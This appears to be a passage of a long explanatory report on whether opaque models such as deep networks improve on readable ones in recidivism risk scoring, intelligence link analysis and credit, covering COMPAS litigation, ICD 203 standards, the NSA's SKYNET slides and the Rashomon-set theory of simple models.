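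*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a deep network predicts reoffending better. The researchers hoped that a language model's general knowledge of crime would help it predict which defendants would reoffend. They added its predictions to a logistic regression that already had the usual inputs and a random forest's predictions, but the language model's predictions contributed nothing significant. It was a poor test, though, because none of the inputs predicted reoffending well in that dataset, not even defendants' previous records.

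*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports models significantly more accurate than RisCanvi, the tool that Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009. An old tool can evidently be improved, but the improvement may not require a deep network.

If the pattern from credit scoring holds, a tabular foundation model would help most where data is scarce, as in a county like Broward, which has fewer than 2,000 usable records. Kentucky, with 250,000, would probably gain less.

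### Why there may be a ceiling

Existing tools all perform within a fairly narrow range. *Man and machine* (2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) cites a median of 0.68 for predicting violence across 19 tools. Better models might raise these figures, but there are reasons to doubt they could raise them much.

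Courts have few informative facts about a defendant. The short point table for Kentucky gives one point for at least two earlier arrests, another for at least three and a third for at least five. The number of earlier arrests alone predicted new crimes about as well as the PSA's seven factors. The boosted trees had more than 30 inputs and reached only 0.759, presumably because many of the inputs, such as earlier charges, felonies and thefts, describe the same past in different ways.

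The records also show who was caught, not who committed a crime. Suppose 400 of 1,000 defendants reoffend and the police catch half of them at random. A model that predicted perfectly who would reoffend would have an AUC of only 0.875, because its high scores for the 200 uncaught offenders would count as mistakes against the records.

Uneven policing makes this worse. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives an invented example of two groups. In both, 3% of people will commit violence, but one group is policed more heavily, so more of its harmless members have risk factors on record. Of the people labelled high risk, more than half in the less-policed group go on to be violent, compared with 11% in the more heavily policed group. A deep network trained on the same records could not distinguish entries that reflected behaviour from those that reflected where the police had been.

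Reoffending also depends on things that happen after the hearing, such as whether the person finds work or gets treatment. Suppose half of defendants have a 20% risk and the other half a 50% risk, and chance decides who reoffends within each group. A model that gave everyone exactly the right risk would have an AUC of about 0.66. An AUC in the 0.60s or 0.70s may therefore be close to the best possible with the facts available at the hearing, although nobody knows how close.

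Nubank's deep network improved on boosted trees mainly because it could use raw transactions. A network for courts might similarly gain from police reports or prison case notes. But a defendant would find it much harder to dispute a pattern in hundreds of pages of notes than a count of earlier arrests.

### Eric Loomis's sentence

In Wisconsin, prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation. He imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in prison.

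Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information, because the company would not reveal how it weighed the inputs. Courts had already held that a defendant must be able to see and dispute what is in the presentence report. Loomis also objected that the score described a group rather than him, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

In July 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It accepted that he could not see how COMPAS calculated his risk. But he had the same report as the judge, which listed 21 questions and answers about matters such as his 12 earlier arrests, and he could check whether the answers were right. He could also argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

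The court did restrict how judges may use the score. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely in the community under supervision. Any presentence report that includes a COMPAS score must also give the judge four warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid revealing how it weighs the factors.
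- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Officials must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.

These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't help the judge decide what to do with the score. A judge who learns that a score of 8 comes from a secret formula cannot work out whether it should have been a 5. The law professor Brandon Garrett, quoted by Rudin and colleagues, pointed out that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

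The court's response about the 21 questions also addresses only part of the problem. Loomis could check whether the facts in the answers were right, but not whether the software had calculated the score correctly or whether its weights were reasonable.

### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

In 2016, the parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, according to *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion article against trade secrecy in criminal cases. Rodríguez found that one of the inputs was wrong, but he couldn't show how much it had raised his score because he didn't know its weight, and nobody corrected the error.

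He went back to the board in 2017 with the same score and argued for release despite it. This time he succeeded, and he left prison in mid-May. The article suggests that he might have gone home much earlier if he could have examined the calculation. That is plausible, but we can't be sure without knowing what the score would have been.

If the tool had been a point table, he could have answered that question by hand. Correcting an error sometimes makes no difference. On the PSA, a defendant whose total drops from 8 points to 7 still scores 5 on the final scale, but can at least see that the error isn't worth contesting.

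The article proposed that courts order companies to disclose their formulas to the defence under a protective order, as courts often do in civil cases. This would protect the company from competitors, and it would give the defendant what he needed as long as the formula was simple enough to use.

### The dispute over COMPAS

Rudin and colleagues tried to work out part of that formula from the outside. They used COMPAS scores for thousands of people in Broward County, which ProPublica reporters had obtained under Florida's open records laws. According to the company's guide, the raw score falls in a straight line as age rises. Someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the guide was right, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

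In the team's reconstruction, the raw violence score falls with age along a bent line, by 0.205 a year up to about age 22 but by only 0.025 a year after about 48. The reconstruction is a conjecture, because the team had no data on many of the questionnaire items and only the company could confirm it.

In a widely read 2016 analysis, ProPublica fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and concluded that black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age and criminal record. The regression assumed that scores changed with age in a straight line. When Rudin and colleagues instead removed their curved age effect from the scores, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race. ProPublica had in effect treated the coefficients of its own readable surrogate as facts about COMPAS, a model whose workings it did not know.

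The team also found many people with long criminal records and low scores. It could not tell whether the low scores came from data entry errors, calculation errors or a rule it didn't know about.

In a reply quoted by Rudin and colleagues, two of the company's employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, called the guide's equation a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that details of how inputs are transformed were beyond its scope. They added that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables and logic. The company has also complained that critics wrongly describe the risk score as using 137 inputs, when most of them serve to identify needs such as treatment.

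The company was right about the inputs, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledged that the violence score uses at most 26. Its defence of the guide is weaker, because a reader who sees an equation there will reasonably assume it is the actual one. The agency's access did not help Loomis or Rodríguez. According to Rudin and colleagues, the reply also described COMPAS as a logistic regression with a few transformed inputs, which would make it about as simple as a credit scorecard. They reported that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

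If that description is correct, secrecy was the only barrier. Researchers spent years arguing over the effect of age, which one row of a published table would have shown. They have never had to infer how the PSA works in this way. Wang and colleagues calculated PSA scores for Broward themselves, and they used Kentucky's records to find that higher PSA scores did not properly match the rates of new crime. They could test COMPAS only in Broward, where someone else had published the scores.

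### What a published deep network would reveal

Suppose a state replaced COMPAS with a deep network that used the same named inputs, and published all the network's weights. The table compares what a defendant could check if officials disclosed the inputs in their case.

| What the defendant wants to know | Public point table | Secret formula | Published deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a recorded fact wrong? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
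| How much did it change the score? | Add up the points | No way to tell | Run the network again |
| Did someone miscalculate? | Add up the points | No way to tell | Run the network again |
| Does the rule make sense? | Read the table | No way to tell | Test many cases |
| Does the same rule apply to everyone? | Read the table | No way to tell | Test many cases |

Publishing the network would have solved Rodríguez's immediate problem, because he, or more likely an expert working for him, could have run it with the wrong answer and then with the right one. That would be an improvement on a secret formula, and a free web page could make the comparison easy.

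But he would have learned only the effect in his own case. Under the PSA, a pending charge adds three points to everyone's score, while in a network its effect could vary from person to person. Correcting an error could even count against a prisoner, as it could against a borrower in the lending example with one hidden unit. The prisoner would then have to convince the board that the network's rule was a fault rather than a real pattern.

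A board also needs to consider facts that the model leaves out. Wang and colleagues suggest that with a point table, officials could take off three points for completing drug treatment, to partly offset four for past drug arrests. They can judge how much the treatment should count by comparing it with the points for other facts. With a network, they would have to adjust the final score without knowing how much the drug arrests had added to it, or whether it already reflected something closely related to treatment.

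Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same defendant, as they can about a borrower, and the study of RisCanvi proposes a policy for such cases. Simple models can have this problem too. But when Wang and colleagues built each of their two-year Kentucky point tables five times from overlapping parts of the data, at least four of the five versions were identical, which rarely happens when deep networks are retrained.

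### Proposed Rule 707

The federal courts have been considering a new rule, Rule 707, for computer-generated evidence presented without an expert witness. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert who relies on software must show that its methods are reliable. A party might avoid this requirement by having someone who only ran the software report the result. Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output itself.

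According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft rule, with the Department of Justice opposed, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) decided not to move the rule forward. Most commenters had thought the term "machine-generated" too broad, and they disagreed about whether an expert should always be required.

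The committee rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and planned to hear from technical experts in the autumn. The rule is therefore not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. It may never take effect. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, quotes a law professor's summary that says the proposal did not survive public comment, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the judiciary's work on AI rules.

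The revised draft would not ban deep networks. Its explanatory note advises that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. But that party could still succeed if an expert described how the system was trained and showed, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes. Courts would also consider whether outsiders had tested the system, whether anyone could reproduce the output, and whether the other side had enough information about how and why the system works. A point table would easily meet the last two criteria.

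Even so, the rule would do little for people with risk scores, because it covers evidence presented at trial, and judges and boards use these scores mainly in bail, sentencing and parole decisions. Loomis argued that COMPAS would fail the reliability test for expert evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to consider the point because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing.

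## What happens to traceable analysis in intelligence agencies?

People whom an intelligence agency suspects usually learn nothing about it, whereas a refused borrower gets a notice and a defendant can at least read the report that contains the risk score. Suspects who don't know they are suspected can't correct a wrong phone number or offer an innocent explanation, so someone inside the agency has to catch any error. That person needs to be able to trace a suspicion back to the records behind it.

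### What an intelligence judgement must show

American intelligence agencies share rules for written analysis, which grew out of their mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces these rules to a 2004 law that led to Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The directive's current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies.

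Four of the nine tradecraft standards in US Intelligence Community Directive 203 matter most for traceable analysis. Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind a judgement and describe anything that affects their quality, such as age or possible deception. They must express likelihood in one of seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%), and explain why they are uncertain. They must distinguish assumptions from evidence and explain how the judgement would change if an assumption proved wrong. They must also assess plausible alternative explanations.

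Suppose an analyst judges it likely, meaning 55–80%, that a woman called Dora carries messages for a smuggling ring. In the report, the analyst cites her call records and an informant, states the assumption that Dora uses the phone registered in her name, and considers whether she might just be related to a member of the ring. If a colleague later learns that her brother uses the phone, anyone can see which judgement no longer holds.

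ICD 203 also requires agencies to review their finished reports against these standards, and an ombuds hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. Dora has no part in either process.

### Predicting a missing contact

Analysts can meet the sourcing standard fairly easily with a link graph, because every line in it stands for a record, such as a phone call or a bank transfer. Graph factorisation predicts contacts that nobody has recorded. Suppose an agency has counted one month of calls from four people to three others, but has no data on calls from Dora to Paul.

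| Caller | Calls to Paul | Calls to Quinn | Calls to Rosa | Caller's A | Caller's B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Dora | no data | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Recipient's A | 3 | 2 | 0 | | |
| Recipient's B | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |

The factorisation gives each person a list of two numbers, here called A and B. The predicted number of calls from caller i to recipient j is

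xᵢⱼ ≈ Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ

where aᵢₖ and bⱼₖ are the k-th numbers in their two lists. In other words, we multiply the A numbers, multiply the B numbers and add the results. A program searches for the lists that come closest to the recorded counts. In this example they fit exactly, so for Dora and Quinn we get 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. For Dora and Paul, the prediction is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 3 calls.

An analyst can trace this prediction. It depends entirely on A, which is highest for Paul and Ben and seems to represent a group around Paul. Dora's known calls match Anna's plus twice Carl's, and Anna phoned Paul three times. The analyst could cite those records and state that Dora's three calls are inferred.

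But the circle around Paul is the analyst's interpretation, because the numbers are unlabeled. With 50 numbers for each of a million people, many of the numbers might not fit any description.

The lists are not unique either. Suppose we add each caller's B to their A, and subtract each recipient's A from their B. Dora now has 3 and 2, and Paul has 3 and −3, so the prediction is still 3 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 3, and every other prediction also stays the same. But Carl's A has risen from 0 to 1, so he now appears to belong to Paul's circle, even though he never phoned Paul. An analyst who used the lists to decide who belonged to the circle could suspect Carl or clear him, depending on which solution the software found.

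In this example, banning negative numbers rules out every solution except the original lists and versions of them with A and B swapped or the units changed. This works because some callers and some recipients belong to just one circle. If everyone belonged partly to both circles, several solutions without negative numbers might fit.

### Adding time

Dunlavy, Kolda and Acar (2011), in *Temporal Link Prediction Using Matrix and Tensor Factorizations*, added a list of numbers for each time period:

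xᵢⱼₜ ≈ Σₖ aᵢₖ bⱼₖ cₜₖ

Here cₜₖ is the strength of pattern k in period t. If pattern A had strengths of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 over the past three months, a simple forecast would use the average, 1.0, and predict three calls from Dora to Paul next month. A forecasting method that allows for seasons could pick up a circle that is active only every third month. The team tested such methods on artificial data and on publication records, where they predicted which researchers would publish at which conferences. The version that included time worked especially well when links followed periodic patterns.

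Including time in the data also makes the lists more trustworthy. If the two circles are busy in different months, an analyst can no longer mix A and B without making some predictions worse, because the same lists have to fit every month. Under fairly mild conditions, only one solution remains, apart from the order and units of the patterns. The analyst must still choose how many patterns to look for, and the software may stop before it finds the best solution.

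### A link score from a graph neural network

A graph neural network is a deep network that works on a table of contacts. Each person starts with a list of features, such as how often they travel. In each layer, the network combines a person's list with those of their contacts and applies a non-linear function. After two layers, a person's list also depends on their contacts' contacts, and after three, on the contacts of those people. The network then calculates a link score for two people from their final lists.

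Suppose a toy version has one layer and each person has one feature. The layer adds the average of a person's contacts' features to their own, subtracts 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. The link score is the product of the two people's results. Dora has a feature of 1 and her contacts average 1, so her result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Paul also has a feature of 1, but his contacts are Anna, with 1, and Ben, with 3. They average 2, so his result is 1 + 2 − 1 = 2. The link score is 1 × 2 = 2.

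If the agency discovers that Ben's record belongs to someone else and deletes it, the average for Paul's contacts falls to 1 and the link score is halved, even though Dora has never spoken to Ben. Ben's record would also affect a factorisation, because it helped determine Paul's list. But once the program has fitted the lists, an analyst can explain a prediction with just two of them.

If everyone has 50 contacts, a score from a three-layer neural network may depend on up to 125,000 people at the third step from each end of the link. An analyst could list all their records as sources, but a reader would learn little about which ones mattered. Post-hoc explanation methods can suggest a few important contacts, but they have the same weaknesses here as in credit.

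### Forecasting events between countries

Intelligence agencies rarely publish their models' results, so outsiders can't tell how much accuracy a graph network adds. The closest public test uses records of events between countries, which software extracts from news reports. Each record lists who did what to whom and when, such as one government threatening another on a certain day.

Schein and colleagues (2015) applied factorisation to these records in *Bayesian Poisson Tensor Factorization for Inferring Multilateral Relations from Sparse Dyadic Event Counts*. Each pattern has four lists of positive numbers, one each for the countries that act, their targets, the types of action and the months. The model treats each event count as random around its predicted value. The model predicted events better than standard tensor factorisations did.

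The patterns were also readable. One was strongest in October 2001, when the United States invaded Afghanistan, and had a small peak in August 1998, when American missiles hit targets there. An expert in international relations could recognise the war on terror from the countries, actions and dates. An analyst studying a phone network may have no public history to check a pattern against.

Later researchers turned to deep networks. RE-GCN (2021), for example, runs a graph neural network on each day's events and carries a summary of every country forward to the next day. Researchers usually test these models with questions such as "Whom will this government threaten tomorrow?" The model ranks the possible answers and scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct one. The average over all questions is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 for a perfect model.

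In *History Repeats Itself*, Gastinger and colleagues (2024) compared 11 such methods with a very simple baseline, which predicts that past events will recur and favours recent or frequent ones. The baseline ranked first or third on three of the five datasets, not all of which cover international events. It beat the more complex models on GDELT, a large collection of news events, but the best of those models beat it on ICEWS, a collection built for crisis warning.

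Later results are similar. *TGB 2.0* (2024), a benchmark with much larger datasets, found that simple methods were often competitive and that most of the complex ones could not run on the largest datasets. *CountTRuCoLa* (2025), which uses only readable rules about how recently and how often events have occurred, performed about as well as leading models.

An analyst can trace the simple baseline's forecasts to particular past events, as the sourcing standard requires. But these tests reward models for predicting routine events, such as another meeting between two allies. Governments most want warning of events that have not happened before, which a rule that the past will repeat itself cannot predict. A deep network might predict them better, but a good average score doesn't show that it does.

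### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

The best public example of a learned model in intelligence work comes from *SKYNET* (2012), a set of leaked slides from the US National Security Agency. The agency knew of a few couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders and wanted to find others from their phone use. It had records for about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan that had not left the Afghanistan–Pakistan region.

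The NSA deliberately did not follow chains of calls from known suspects. Such a link graph would have let an analyst point to a call between two people. Instead, the only connection was that a person's phone behaved like a courier's, for instance by travelling more than most.

The model was a random forest, not a deep network. The agency's earlier, simpler method averaged the known couriers' behaviour and looked for phones whose activity was close to that average. The table gives each method's false alarm rate when the agency set the threshold to miss half of the known couriers.

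| Method | False alarm rate | False alarms among 55 million | Already monitored, in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 11 million | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | 1 |
| Random forest, with added numbers | 0.008% | 4,400 | 6 |

The added numbers came from intelligence reports containing the word "courier". The agency kept the mobile phones among them that had "interesting" travel patterns.

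The gain from the opaque model was far larger than any in lending or insurance, but the averaging method was crude. The slides include no results for a logistic regression or a short point table, either of which might have achieved much of the same gain.

Even at the lowest false alarm rate, a flag would be poor evidence against any one person. Suppose there were 100 couriers among the 55 million phones. The best model would find 50 of them and raise about 4,400 false alarms, so a flagged person would have roughly a 1% chance of being a courier, which is "almost no chance" in ICD 203's vocabulary. The agency could get better odds by looking only at the highest scores, but it was already monitoring just six of the top 100 phones. That was 46 times as many as a random choice would have produced, though being under surveillance doesn't prove that someone is a courier.

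### Auditing from test results alone

Outsiders have never seen the forest or its data, so they can judge it only by the tests reported on the slides. The agency had seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards from known couriers. It left out each pair in turn, trained the model on the rest and checked whether it could find the missing one. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate. If the model found four of them, it could plausibly find anywhere from 18% to 90% of all couriers.

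The 0.008% false alarm rate comes from eight phones in a random sample of 100,000. Given sampling error, the total for 55 million could plausibly be between about 1,900 and 8,700. The totals of 4,400 and 99,000 are extrapolations from that sample, not counts of people the agency flagged.

Patrick Ball, research director of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, thought random forests were a good method but the validation was inadequate. He told SC Magazine that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative. Seven couriers who worked for the same organisation may well have habits that other couriers don't share, and the test can't show whether the model would miss a different kind of courier.

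Ball also objected to testing a model on its own training records, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The objection doesn't seem to apply to the seven couriers, since the agency held them out, but it may apply to the 100,000 random phones, which the agency appears to have used both to train the forest and to count false alarms. A forest can partly memorise its training data, so the true false-alarm rate could be higher.

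Adding the numbers cut the false alarm rate, but the mean reciprocal rank for known couriers fell from about 1/10 to 1/14. Some of the added numbers may also have belonged to phones that the agency was already monitoring. If the agency didn't remove these before counting monitored phones in the top 100, the count would have overstated the model's performance by including phones that the model had been trained to find.

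The Intercept (2015), which published the slides, reported that they labelled Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, a member of al-Qaeda. His movements and calls resembled those of couriers. The CNN analyst Peter Bergen pointed out that any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be a suspect by that standard. An analyst following ICD 203 would have had to consider the obvious alternative, that Zaidan's work as a journalist explained the pattern. The slides contain no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

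The label may have come from other intelligence rather than from the random forest, so the case doesn't show that the model made a mistake. But Zaidan could respond in an interview with The Intercept only because someone had leaked the slides.

Grothoff and Porup went much further in a February 2016 Ars Technica article, *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, arguing that many people killed on the basis of phone data may have been innocent. No public evidence shows that SKYNET's output led directly to a drone strike. The slides describe preliminary results, and the agency had a reason to keep a courier alive, since he might lead it to someone more important.

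Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the program chose targets alone, and suggests that people probably weighed this kind of analysis alongside other sources before a strike. That weakens the claim about deaths, but leaves open how much weight they gave the score. Just Security notes that outsiders cannot know without more transparency about the drone programme.

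### Applying the analytic standards to AI

One response is to hold AI systems to the same standards as analysts. In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) propose rating a system from 0 to 3 on each of ICD 203's nine standards. A tool that summarises documents might score well on separating evidence from conclusions if it links each summary to the original reports and states the assumptions behind its design. It would score badly on considering alternatives if it offered only one reading of unclear material.

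The scorecard would give agencies a common set of questions, but Blasch and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical examples. A high score could also mislead, because a graph neural network might come with links to its input records and good documentation of its design even though nobody could explain why it had connected two people.

McMahon, an American intelligence analyst, set out what a generative AI tool would need to do to meet two of the standards. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights and went the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should state those facts, with a citation, before it describes the driving as evasive. It should revise its conclusion if a later report shows that someone else was driving. It should also offer a plausible alternative and explain why the evidence for that alternative is weaker.

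McMahon proposes adding a passage to ICD 203 that would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on their own judgement and be able to explain their reasoning and evidence. He leaves out the machine learning that sorts and processes data beforehand, partly because analysts may not know when someone has used it. The passage would therefore not cover a model like SKYNET's random forest, or a graph network that selects which names reach an analyst. The analyst could explain every step taken after receiving a name without knowing why the model selected it.

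Other rules partly fill this gap. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a standard in December 2024 for how analysts must cite public and commercial data, including AI services. Under ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as ICD 505, people who receive intelligence data that AI has produced or substantially influenced should be told so, unless security prevents it. This notice can be a watermark, which alerts analysts to be careful but doesn't show them what to check.

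### What analysts need explained

*Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, treats an explanation as a way for two parties to agree on which facts matter and why. It distinguishes three levels: a cluster is a group of features that tend to occur together, a belief is a reason why they do, and a policy connects the belief to an action.

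In our example, the cluster might be that Dora and Anna phone the same people, the belief that both work for Paul, and the policy that the agency should monitor anyone who works for him. A factorisation can show the cluster, but neither a factorisation nor a graph network supplies the belief, because both learn which contacts occur together and not why. An analyst who treats the cluster as proof of the belief is making an assumption, which ICD 203 requires them to state.

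CREST recommends that explanations include relevant causes, suit their audience and allow for a conversation. *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI* (Baber, McCormick and Apperly, 2022) found that few AI systems let users dispute an explanation. The paper uses an exercise for intelligence analysts in which different documents mention boxes of "machine parts", "electricals" and white powder. One analyst might argue that these are the same boxes and that the harmless labels are a cover. A colleague could challenge this by asking what would follow if the boxes really contained machine parts. A list of the words that most influenced a model would not answer that question.

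ICD 505 gives staff the right to review, challenge and reject a model's findings, but they may not use that right much. Baber and colleagues describe an experiment in which people managed road traffic with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. Participants often set out to confirm the computer's answers and missed its errors. The researchers consider this especially risky when a system is right more than about 80% of the time, because people then have to check closely for mistakes they seldom see. Errors could therefore be harder to catch in a more accurate model.

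### Who checks the models

ICD 505, signed in January 2025, is the closest thing American intelligence agencies have to the banks' guidance on validation. It requires their AI to be auditable, and each agency must periodically audit its own systems in a form that its staff can review and verify. Agencies must also enter their models in a central register, test them for unexpected changes in performance and keep a list of any exemptions they grant from the minimum safeguards.

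The directive does not require the auditors to be independent of the developers, as bank validators are supposed to be. Agencies must report exemptions to ODNI within three days, which gives someone outside the agency a chance to object. But an outsider who doubted an audit would have to persuade people with the right security clearance to repeat it.

It is unclear how much of this still applies. ICD 505's minimum safeguards came from a 2024 presidential memorandum. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded that memorandum and "associated guidance" on 5 June, but doesn't mention ICD 505 by name. It calls for a replacement policy on governing AI by early September and standard testing methods by early October, though the agencies may keep the methods classified.

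Some duties do not depend on either memorandum. By law, the Director of National Intelligence must maintain AI policies that cover documentation and audits, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies, Standards*. But the director has wide discretion over what those policies require. In March 2026, Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* reported that the office was drafting standards meant to speed up the use of AI.

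A White House memorandum calls for AI in national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. An agency could meet the memorandum's definitions of all four terms by testing a system's results and correcting its faults, without anyone knowing why the system had flagged a particular person. The memorandum also requires respect for civil liberties and makes agency heads responsible for it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, dismissed this as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

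Outside oversight in the United States has also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes, lost its quorum in January 2025 when the president removed its three Democratic members.

European countries rely more on permanent outside inspectors. Dutch law makes the intelligence services responsible for the quality of their algorithms and models, and forbids them to act against a person solely because of an automated analysis. A review committee, the CTIVD, checks whether they comply. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner inspects the agencies and can call on a panel of technical experts. These inspectors can see classified systems, but they would face the same difficulty judging a large network as a bank's validator does.

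Britain has also considered approving systems before analysts use them. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for the government's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, examined how to present AI-based intelligence to ministers and senior officials. It proposed a formal accreditation programme, which Tsolova (2024) summarises for the trade body techUK. Systems would have to meet minimum standards of security, robustness and transparency, with a record of known biases. Each organisation would then use an accredited process to test whether a system suited a particular problem. This resembles the two-part validation suggested for banks that use tabular foundation models.

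None of these checks gives the person concerned an explanation. ODNI describes a US procedure that lets some foreigners complain about alleged violations of law in signals intelligence. It covers only data transferred to the United States from approved countries, which do not include Pakistan, and a public authority in the approved country must forward the complaint. Even a European who complains receives a standard reply that neither confirms nor denies surveillance, so they would not learn whether a model had flagged them or why.

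## Can a model be both accurate and readable?

Nobody would need to explain an opaque model if a readable one predicted just as well. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a readable model usually does, and considers it a myth that accurate predictions from tabular data with meaningful inputs require an opaque model. Once analysts have prepared such data well, deep networks and boosted trees often predict no better than logistic regressions or short lists of rules.

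Rudin gives the example of a 2018 FICO competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an additive model, which adds up one curve per input and needs no separate explanation, and won a prize. Rudin reports that the readable and opaque models performed equally well. One such result doesn't show that equal performance is common, so Rudin also offers a mathematical reason to expect it.

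### Why a simple model might exist

The reasoning starts from the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a 1950 film whose characters describe the same crime in different ways. It is the set of all models that fit a dataset about as well as the best one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

R(θ) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ}

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's average error on the training data, and f̂ is the model with the lowest error. The number θ is the amount of extra error that still counts as "about as well". The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

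If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Suppose 1% of the models in F are good, and the simple models are a random sample of F. Then 459 simple models are enough for a 99% chance that at least one is good, because the chance that none are is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 0.01. Semenova and colleagues give similar examples but call them artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random. All the simple models might lie in a part of F where every model predicts badly.

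The main theorem of Semenova and colleagues therefore sets three conditions. First, a small change in a model's predictions must change its error only slightly. Second, every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Third, the Rashomon set must be large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, so that the nearby simple models fall inside it too. They admit that most of these conditions are hard to check in practice. The second condition also nearly assumes the conclusion.

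The 2021 paper *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends an easier test, which is to run several different kinds of model on the same data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the set of models with close to the best accuracy) is probably large, and it is worth looking for a readable model.

### Why chance favours simple models

Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on luck, such as a lost job. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that such randomness tends to make simple models competitive.

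Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10% of cases and a simple one about 15%. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, the error rates become 26% and 29%. The complex model's lead shrinks from five percentage points to three, while the sampling error in measuring its error rate on 1,000 cases grows from just under one point to 1.4. The noise also leads complex models to fit chance patterns in their training data, so an analyst who checks them on new data will tend to switch to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family performs nearly as well as the best one. Researchers found this larger share on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

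Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses this theory to explain where deep networks succeed. Large networks dominate image recognition, where the right answer doesn't depend on chance because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin writes that these networks have made no dent in many problems with random outcomes "because they can't".

### Testing the argument on credit

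Deep networks can evidently improve on other models even when outcomes are random. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers better than CatBoost on nearly every credit dataset, and Baesens and colleagues found that it also predicted the size of losses better on six of seven datasets.

The improvements were small enough, though, that the answer depends on θ. Suppose, loosely, that a model counts as equally good if its average AUC is within 0.05 of the best. Then logistic regression belongs to the Rashomon set, since it was 0.049 behind. If the limit is 0.01, even CatBoost is excluded. The theory doesn't determine which limit a lender should use, because that depends on what the extra accuracy is worth.

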